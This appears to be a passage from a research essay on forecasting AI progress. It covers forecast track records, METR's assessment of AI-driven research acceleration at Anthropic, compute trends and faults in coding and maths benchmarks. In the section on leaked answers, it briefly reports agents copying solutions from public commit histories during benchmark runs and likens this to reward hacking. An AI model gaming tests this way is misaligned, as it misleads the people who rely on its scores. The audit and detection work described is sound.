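The same survey also asked about effects outside the tests. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024 the combined figure was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it from $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

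The revenue forecast was off by a factor of 1.9. The seven-month trend was off by more for Opus 4.6, even though Epoch AI calls the revenue result the most striking of the survey. Revenue may be about as predictable as a time horizon, since people can extrapolate both from past figures.

Forecasters had less evidence about other effects. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Epoch AI mentions another study in which biology experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, drastically underestimated this ability.

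### How *AI 2027* has done so far

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI fully automates programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress", with 1 meaning exactly on schedule. A development that took 20 months instead of the predicted 10, for instance, would have a pace of 0.5. Combining the results by category gave between 58% and 66%, which the group summarised as roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Counting each of the 15 predictions separately would have raised the mean to 75% and the median to 84%, but the group rejected this method because seven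 of the 15 concerned computing power and would have dominated the result.

Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well short of the predicted 85%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the group's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the group's originally published curve, which contained an error.

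The poor grade for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up research, has a different cause. The AI Futures Project explains that it assumed too much uplift at the start because, in April 2025, METR hadn't yet published a trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The project's estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025, so the low grade comes largely from overestimating how much uplift AI already provided when the forecast was made.

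At 65% of the predicted pace, the events forecast for 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

That changed in November 2026, when METR reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had increased by a factor of 1.9 and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this much acceleration by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model.

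But time horizons are well behind the scenario. In the central forecast behind the 1.04 grade, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours early in the year. If that doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach only about 20 hours by December. Either AI can accelerate research with much shorter horizons than the scenario assumed, or METR's estimate of the acceleration is too high.

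Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, which used a similar measure and published more of its data, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. So it is too early to count the November estimate as a success for *AI 2027*.

### Forecasts of general AI

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people at most work can't yet be scored, but their revisions show how stable they are. During 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later. By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028, and the project reported slightly shorter timelines again in August.

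The largest change followed METR's November report. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They define the term as roughly the point at which a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its AI ones. Several of the methods behind the new date extend recent trends, including trends in programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, so the forecast shares many weaknesses with the ones it replaces.

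Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also revised its views in both directions. Its *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of early automation because progress in 2025 hadn't been unusually fast. Its later *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised an estimate that had been too low. Its author had expected time horizons on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but now puts the factor at around 20.

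Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so earlier, since AI companies had already described similar acceleration. A good forecast should change when surprising evidence arrives, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change. If a group's predicted dates keep moving earlier, the group is probably giving new evidence too little weight.

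Forecasts in larger surveys have mostly moved earlier too. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date at which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys one year apart, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public prediction platform, went from about 50 years away to about five. But the wording of a survey question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so an individual date is not very informative even when the direction of change is clear.

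Some long-range forecasts have succeeded. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting nearly everything right. He predicted some events too late, such as American restrictions on chip exports to China, which came in 2022 instead of 2024, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. But this forecast became famous because it did well, and Scott Alexander, who wrote the praise, co-authored *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. The less successful predictions listed in *2025 in AI predictions* include Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and another person's estimate of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

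### How few independent tests there are

The one-year checks, the 2025 survey and the grading of *AI 2027* cover almost the same period, during which a few companies were improving reasoning models by similar methods. Scores on the five benchmarks in the survey are also correlated, so one advance in training can make several forecasts come true at once. The evidence is therefore closer to two independent observations, one for 2025 and one for 2026, than to a dozen.

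Two observations are weak evidence of whether a forecaster's stated uncertainty is right. Suppose someone gives 80% ranges and both results fall inside them. If the ranges were so narrow that they caught only half of all results, this would still happen a quarter of the time. Forecasts of unlikely events are harder to judge. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers were still in control at Anthropic in November. If human researchers are still in control everywhere in December, we will learn almost nothing about whether 10% was too high.

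Some forecasts cannot be tested because the measure changes before they come due. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework in 2025, so one of the survey's questions has no answer. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. METR has changed its task suite twice since the 2025 forecast for month-long work. Planned Obsolescence had warned in early 2026 that METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure that year's best models.

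The record therefore supports extending a well-measured trend by about a year, with a margin of at least a factor of two either way. It gives much weaker support for predicting the year in which a benchmark will saturate, and almost none for predicting when research or other work will be automated. The ECI-based forecast for October 2028 will test extrapolation over a longer period.

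## What drives the trend and whether it can last

Past forecasts support extending a trend by about a year. Extending it further requires knowing what produces the trend, so that forecasters can measure how much of each input is left. AI progress has measurable inputs, and several of them are limited.

### What goes into a better model

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats a model's capability as the product of training compute (the amount of computation used to train it) and "compute multipliers" (better methods that have the same effect as more computation). If a company trains with three times as much compute as last year and its methods are three times as efficient, the new model is as good as one trained with last year's methods and nine times last year's compute.

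Before the recent speed-up, training compute grew by a factor of three to four a year, about as fast as time horizons. To keep this up, companies need ever more chips and electricity. If the price and energy use of a calculation both fall by 30% a year, a 3.5-fold annual increase in compute still raises a company's bill and power consumption about 2.5-fold each year. A company whose data centres draw 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need about 15 gigawatts three years later. After 2030, growth at this rate would cost trillions of dollars, so it will probably slow at some point. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so outsiders should have some warning of a slowdown.

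Money doesn't seem to be the limit yet. Todd estimates that revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and that it has grown at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. Since 2025, revenue has grown faster than the historical rate for training compute, although companies also have to spend some of it on running the models for customers.

Reasoning models do better when they work on a problem for longer, and Toby Ord suspects that this extra computation has been the main source of recent gains. If so, progress should soon slow, because someone has to pay for the computation every time a model runs. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) reads an OpenAI chart as showing that AI use by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled in five weeks last summer, to $7,500 a day. If the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, it comes to about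 $190,000 per working year, and three more doublings would raise it to $1.5 million. dprkay expects only a few more doublings before the cost becomes untenable, though less wasteful use could delay that by some months.

Compute multipliers come from researchers, who need computing power for their experiments. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year, and notes that companies can't train new experts quickly. Efficiency is the hardest input for outsiders to track, since companies keep their best methods secret, and it is also the input that AI can most directly speed up.

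### How reinforcement learning could give a temporary speed-up

A company can also get a large increase in one input by moving computing power from another. Until 2024, developers spent most of their training compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and very little on reinforcement learning. They could therefore multiply the amount of reinforcement learning without buying many more chips. Suppose pretraining takes 99 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1:

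| Compute for reinforcement learning | Total compute | Share of total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | |
| 10 | 109 | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 199 | 50% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 1,099 | 91% | 452% |

If total compute grows 3.5-fold a year and all of the increase goes to reinforcement learning, the first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute takes less than a month, the second about six months and the third 16 months. Each later one takes nearly two years. If every tenfold increase adds about the same amount of capability, progress is fast while reinforcement learning uses a small share of total compute and slows once it uses a large share.

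The previous section's forecast of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 rests on this argument. It predicts that the doubling time of time horizons will return from about 3.5 months to the earlier seven, but that models will keep the gains already made. Two years at the faster rate give about 3.4 extra doublings, so horizons would stay roughly ten times as long as the old trend implied.

The data don't show this slowdown so far. The latest reported doubling time is 3.6 months, and the best ECI score has risen at a steady rate since September 2024. Yet dprkay believes that reinforcement learning already takes so much of training compute that it may be impossible to double its share again. If that is right, developers can no longer scale up reinforcement learning quickly by giving it a larger share, and something else must be keeping progress fast. They may have learned to get more out of each unit of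 reinforcement learning, or AI may be helping them find better methods. The slowdown could also be late, because changes in training budgets take months to show up in released models. The argument remains plausible for 2027, but its forecast for 2026 looks wrong.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is keeping progress fast comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to the summary Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, they saw test scores of unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

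The main public result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). On dprkay's reading of the chart, the new rate is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. METR's overall estimate is a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3, relative to March 2024 to October 2025. That estimate also draws on evidence METR can't publish.

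The unreleased models affect the estimate. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae writes that METR's figure is higher because it includes data from newer models. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with otherwise unchanged progress, although the public models alone could still be read that way.

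METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though compute growth still contributes to progress as it did before. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI help, but this estimate doesn't cover late 2025, when other causes probably played a large part.

Little of the evidence for the 80% is public. In an episode for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez points out that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. This timing is weak evidence, because many other things at Anthropic changed in the same months. Rodriguez also says that researchers see early signs of Claude doing major research by itself in several parts of the training process. One of them told METR that the team had found very promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and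 see which worked.

Staff surveys add little evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the survey's small sample, its framing and earlier findings that people judge such effects badly.

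The redactions covered most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

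METR doesn't appear to have softened its findings to please Anthropic. It takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. That report had put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

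### Other explanations for the acceleration

Toby Ord has suggested that part of the rise is a one-time jump. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and a larger model usually brings a step up in ability. After allowing for this step, he finds that Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. At that rate, the AECI would gain about 21 points a year, so a first-year gain of 29 would include a jump of about 8 points. The forecast for the next year would then be 21 points rather than 29, unless there was another jump.

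dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and got a good fit with a later slope 1.63 times the old one. The same chart without a jump gives 1.9, so the size of the acceleration depends on an assumption that the few data points can't settle. dprkay's own guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has reached 2 only recently.

dprkay suggests a way to reconcile a jump in capability with METR's finding about training compute. Mythos may have used about as much compute as the long-run trend implied, while Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used much less. Compute would then have grown at its usual average rate but in uneven steps, and capability would have risen unevenly too.

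Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic did not redact, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a reason to put the true figure somewhat above 1.4, but how far depends on how much one trusts METR's judgment of data that outsiders cannot examine.

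Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that when the best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, the change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't change in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If AI help had caused a further acceleration on top of the one in 2024, the best models should now be improving at about four times the original rate, but they are not. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's change may be the same speed-up from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had, a year later.

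Some of METR's own results fit this explanation. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth in earlier years may have been unusually low, which would make a normal rate look like an acceleration. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the catching-up explanation against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but the data convinced him of the result instead.

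If Anthropic sped up by copying methods its rivals already used, it should have slowed down once it caught up with them. But by nostalgebraist's own account, Anthropic has reached the lead and is still improving faster than OpenAI. He attributes this to Anthropic having improved somewhat faster before the change, a difference that a doubling would preserve. He could be right, in which case Anthropic's progress will slow when its gains from reinforcement learning run out.

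Other inputs may have grown as well. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report, two mentioned hiring, one as the most important factor and the other as one of the top two. Anthropic redacted a third researcher's favoured explanation, disclosing only that it was a factor other than AI. Hiring could explain part of the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that METR thinks neither a hiring spree nor a single research breakthrough explains why it has lasted so long.

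The measured rate of progress also depends on which benchmarks an index includes. Todd guesses that the AECI contains more programming and agentic tasks than the ECI, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. Claude's progress would then look faster on Anthropic's index if Claude had improved mostly at programming. But an index can also understate progress. METR notes that mathematics scores haven't sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

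The evidence supports a real acceleration at Anthropic, by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. The evidence that AI help caused most of that acceleration is much weaker.

### How much AI must be helping

Cotra checks the claim about AI help by calculating how much faster researchers would have to work to double the rate of progress. Suppose compute and better methods have so far contributed one unit of progress each. If progress doubles to four units while compute grows at its old rate, methods have to contribute three units, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods contributed two-thirds of the original progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a factor of between 2 and 3.

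Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power for experiments doesn't grow faster, researchers have to get 4 to 9 times as much done to double or triple the rate of discovery. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she concludes that each researcher today may need to get about 10 times as much done.

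The staff's figure of 12 is close to this, but it comes from the kind of poll that METR distrusts. Other evidence gives a lower bound well below 10. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) infers from the same figure that programming agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and the inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

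On Cotra's assumptions, a twofold gain for researchers would speed up the discovery of methods by a factor of 1.4 and overall progress by 1.2 to 1.3. That is about what Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected for this year before METR's report changed his mind. METR attributes most of a doubling to AI help. Either researchers are gaining far more than the public evidence about code can establish, or METR attributes too much to AI, or the assumptions about experiments are too pessimistic.

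### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress could in principle keep accelerating without any other input growing faster. Whether it does depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let $A$ stand for the efficiency of methods, $L$ for research labour and $K$ for computing power for experiments. Adding a term for harder ideas to Cotra's assumption gives

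$$\text{growth rate of } A \;\propto\; \sqrt{L K}\cdot A^{-\beta}$$

A larger $\beta$ means that ideas run out faster. Suppose AI does all the research, so that $L$ grows in proportion to $A$, and that $K$ stays fixed. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{1/2-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.3, each doubling of efficiency makes the next about 15% faster. If $\beta$ is 0.7, each doubling makes the next about 13% slower, and the feedback fades out unless companies keep adding experiments. A modest difference in $\beta$ can therefore mean runaway growth or a slowdown. METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks would help estimate $\beta$, but Anthropic redacted that as well.

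The feedback is weaker in practice than in this calculation because people still do much of the work. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though there are signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. But experiments are growing with the supply of chips, which strengthens the feedback.

Even a small $\beta$ doesn't guarantee an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) shows that growth can reach infinity on a finite date, as a hyperbola does, only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. The generation time is how long it takes to build a better AI and put it to work on the next one. Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching such a date.

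Rodriguez describes a future in which Anthropic makes two years of progress in one year, then in six months, then in three months and then in six weeks. If the halving continued, progress would become infinite by the end of the second year. But if each round also needed two months of training and testing that nobody could shorten, ten rounds would take 44 months instead of 24, and the pace would level off at two years of progress every two months. That would still be 12 times the original rate, so the two-month minimum would rule out infinite growth but wouldn't be very reassuring.

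Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training one or two months apart, but the generation time may be longer than those gaps. Their training runs may have overlapped, and dprkay suspects that some of them share a pretrained base with public models. The full cycle also includes the time researchers need to learn to use a new model well.

Evidence from outside Anthropic gives less support to a strong feedback loop. OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, and Naam points out that the length of real research tasks its agents could handle grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. METR can't rule out much faster progress within six months. It found no major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding because its view changed several times as it learned more.

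### What would show which way the trend is bending

The known causes could speed up the trend or slow it down, and the next year should provide some evidence of which effect is stronger. If the AECI rises by about 29 points between October 2026 and October 2027, Anthropic has kept its new pace but the feedback isn't compounding. A gain of 40 or more without a much larger model would suggest that the feedback is compounding. A gain of about 21 points would support Ord's estimate, and 15 would mean that the acceleration was temporary.

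Progress at OpenAI and Google provides a separate check. Both companies also use AI agents in their research, so if AI help is the main cause, their progress should speed up as their agents improve, even though they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning earlier. If only Anthropic's models sped up and their progress then slowed to the rate of its rivals, nostalgebraist's explanation would be much more plausible. If the time horizon's doubling time returned to about seven months across all companies, that would show that the argument from reinforcement learning was right about the slowdown but predicted it too early.

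A year of slower growth in computing power would be especially informative. If capability kept rising at the same rate, better methods would have to be compensating, and AI help with research would be a likely reason. If progress slowed in step with computing power, forecasters could base their predicted dates on the construction of data centres and power stations.

All of these checks rely on tasks that software can score. Kinniment and colleagues also rate models on open-ended research tasks. If those ratings stayed flat while the AECI kept rising, the acceleration would be real but too narrow for AI to take over the research that drives it. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will release its own analysis of its speed of progress within weeks. The analysis would be most useful if it included efficiency gains and research spending over time, which would let outsiders estimate how fast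 ideas are getting harder to find.

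## Errors, leaked answers and test conditions in benchmarks

A trend in benchmark scores can mislead even when the forecaster has chosen the right curve, because the scores may be wrong. In 2026 auditors found serious faults in several of the benchmarks that AI companies cite most. Some faults make models look better than they are, and others worse. Faults distort an extrapolation most when their effect changes as models improve.

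### Tasks that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source software projects. The model receives a report and the project's code and writes a fix, which must pass a set of tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI chose the tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

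They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details the description never mentions. For example, one set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features the description left out. For example, one description covered only one of the three bugs tested.

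The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

Even a small share of faulty tasks can bend a trend. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks are unsolvable:

| Sound tasks solved | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|
| 25% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 90% |

The fault barely distorts measured progress while scores are low. A model that doubles its success on sound tasks from 25% to 50% also doubles its score. Near the top, the fault hides most of the progress. A model that improves from 90% to 99% on sound tasks fails a tenth as many of them, but its recorded failure rate only drops from 19% to 10.9%. On the logistic scale that the ECI uses, the real gain is 2.4 units and the measured gain is 0.65. Progress seems to stop at 90%, and a forecaster who fits a sigmoid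 to the scores could mistake the benchmark's ceiling for a limit of AI.

If all 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and the benchmark's faults may largely explain this slowdown. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 percentage points. A model that scores 80% has solved about 96% of the sound tasks if it passed none of the faulty ones, but about 88% if it passed 31 of them.

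OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty. An independent check of the whole set, reported in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

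A score of 80.3% means the best model solved 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound. The model must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks by the engineers' count, or 56 by the agents' count. Overly lenient tests could explain some of these passes, but the engineers named this as the main fault in only about 69 tasks and the agents in about 30. In the other cases, the model may have guessed the missing requirements or known the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the public records of past changes to the code.

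Even mathematics problems with a single correct answer can contain errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, the company corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Correcting errors in FrontierMath raised scores but left the rankings broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports a rise of about 10 points for Claude Fable 5 on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. A chart that joined old scores to new ones would show a jump even if no model had improved. Epoch AI has therefore also published scores on the corrected problems for some earlier models.

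OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, which could give its models an advantage. This access can't explain most of the result, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41.

The same faults affect tests in which a model operates a computer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures from five such benchmarks and found that 15.3% were not the agent's fault (95% interval 10.4 to 22.0%). In one case the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. In another it correctly listed five book recommendations, but the scoring program rejected the answer. This share should grow as models improve, because real failures become rarer while the faulty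 tasks stay in the benchmark.

### Tests that accept wrong answers

Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they couldn't find undeserved passes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) looks for these in SWE-bench Verified. It generates plausible but wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests that catch them. This strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks and lowered the scores of the top five agents by 14.56 points on average. All of the top 30 agents changed rank. Some of the new tests may be too strict, in which case the old scores were inflated by less than the drop suggests.

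METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project owners would send back many AI solutions to SWE-bench tasks that pass every automatic check.

SWE-bench Verified is therefore both too strict and too lenient. These errors may partly cancel out in a single score, but they affect a trend differently, because lenient tests can give points to models at any level, while unsolvable tasks mainly limit the scores of the best models.

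### How researchers detect leaked answers

Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in the training data, often happens unintentionally. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and the human-written fix usually remains in the project's code. A developer who trains a model on the latest version of that code therefore includes the answer, even without using the benchmark. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found that more than 85% of the source projects appear in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code, and that more than half of the fixes are still in those projects.

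The most direct way to detect a leaked answer is to prompt the model to reproduce it. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on every SWE-bench Verified task, varying the prompts over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID. This proves that the models were trained on material from those tasks, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

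*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates the points for four base models, models that have only been pretrained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next test questions in their original order, with the correct answers and a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96% of the tasks in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a science quiz. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base were 9% and zero.

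The researchers then recalculated the average over 20 benchmarks, with every recited task marked wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Recited tasks marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, and its HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7%, which can't be a fair measure of its programming ability. The adjusted scores can be too low because a model might have solved some of the recited tasks anyway. On the other hand, the method misses tasks that a model remembers but didn't recite.

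Researchers can also check for leaked answers by comparing a model's scores on old tasks with its scores on tasks written after its training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI reports that it scored 39.0% on 20 vulnerabilities from the three months before its release. Leaks may not explain the whole gap, because the new tasks could be harder, and OpenAI warns that some of them may be impossible under the test's conditions.

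*AlgoBench* (2026) separates the effect of difficulty from that of leaks by also testing modified versions of the same problems. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the original programming problems from 2020 but only 63.8% of those from 2024. On the modified versions, its scores were 38.2 and 23.1 points lower, at 44.2% and 40.7%, so the problems had become only slightly harder. Most of the 18.6-point drop on the originals therefore probably reflects GPT-4o's greater exposure to the older problems in training.

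An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test, as agents did when they copied from commit histories on SWE-bench Pro. This resembles the reward hacks that METR looks for in its own runs. Because the lookup happens after training, searching the training data wouldn't reveal it.

### Training towards the test

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without leaked answers by training it on many tasks of the same kind. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases where the test tasks themselves enter the training data.

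Small changes to the tasks can reveal whether a model is already familiar with them. The benchmark MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE, for instance by requiring lowercase file names, and adjusts the tests to match. In a replication, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, dropped from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be somewhat harder, so the effect of familiarity is probably no larger than these drops.

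Practice on similar tasks can also teach a model useful skills. If a company trains a model on thousands of bug reports and it gets better at fixing bugs, the improvement is real and customers benefit. But it is a mistake to treat the higher score as evidence of equal progress in work that the company didn't train for. Both models still solved more than 60% of the altered tasks, so most of their success did not depend on the exact original wording.

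### Harness, budget and scoring rule

The harness can greatly affect a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Researchers call it weak elicitation when the set-up fails to bring out what a model can do.

The scoring rule can matter even more. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and emails from several programs. Software checks each result against an average of about 27 checkpoints. Under the full-completion rule, a task counts only if the agent passes every checkpoint, while under the partial-credit rule the agent earns points for each one it passes. In the same runs, Claude Opus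 4.8 scored 20.6% for full completion and 54.8% for partial credit.

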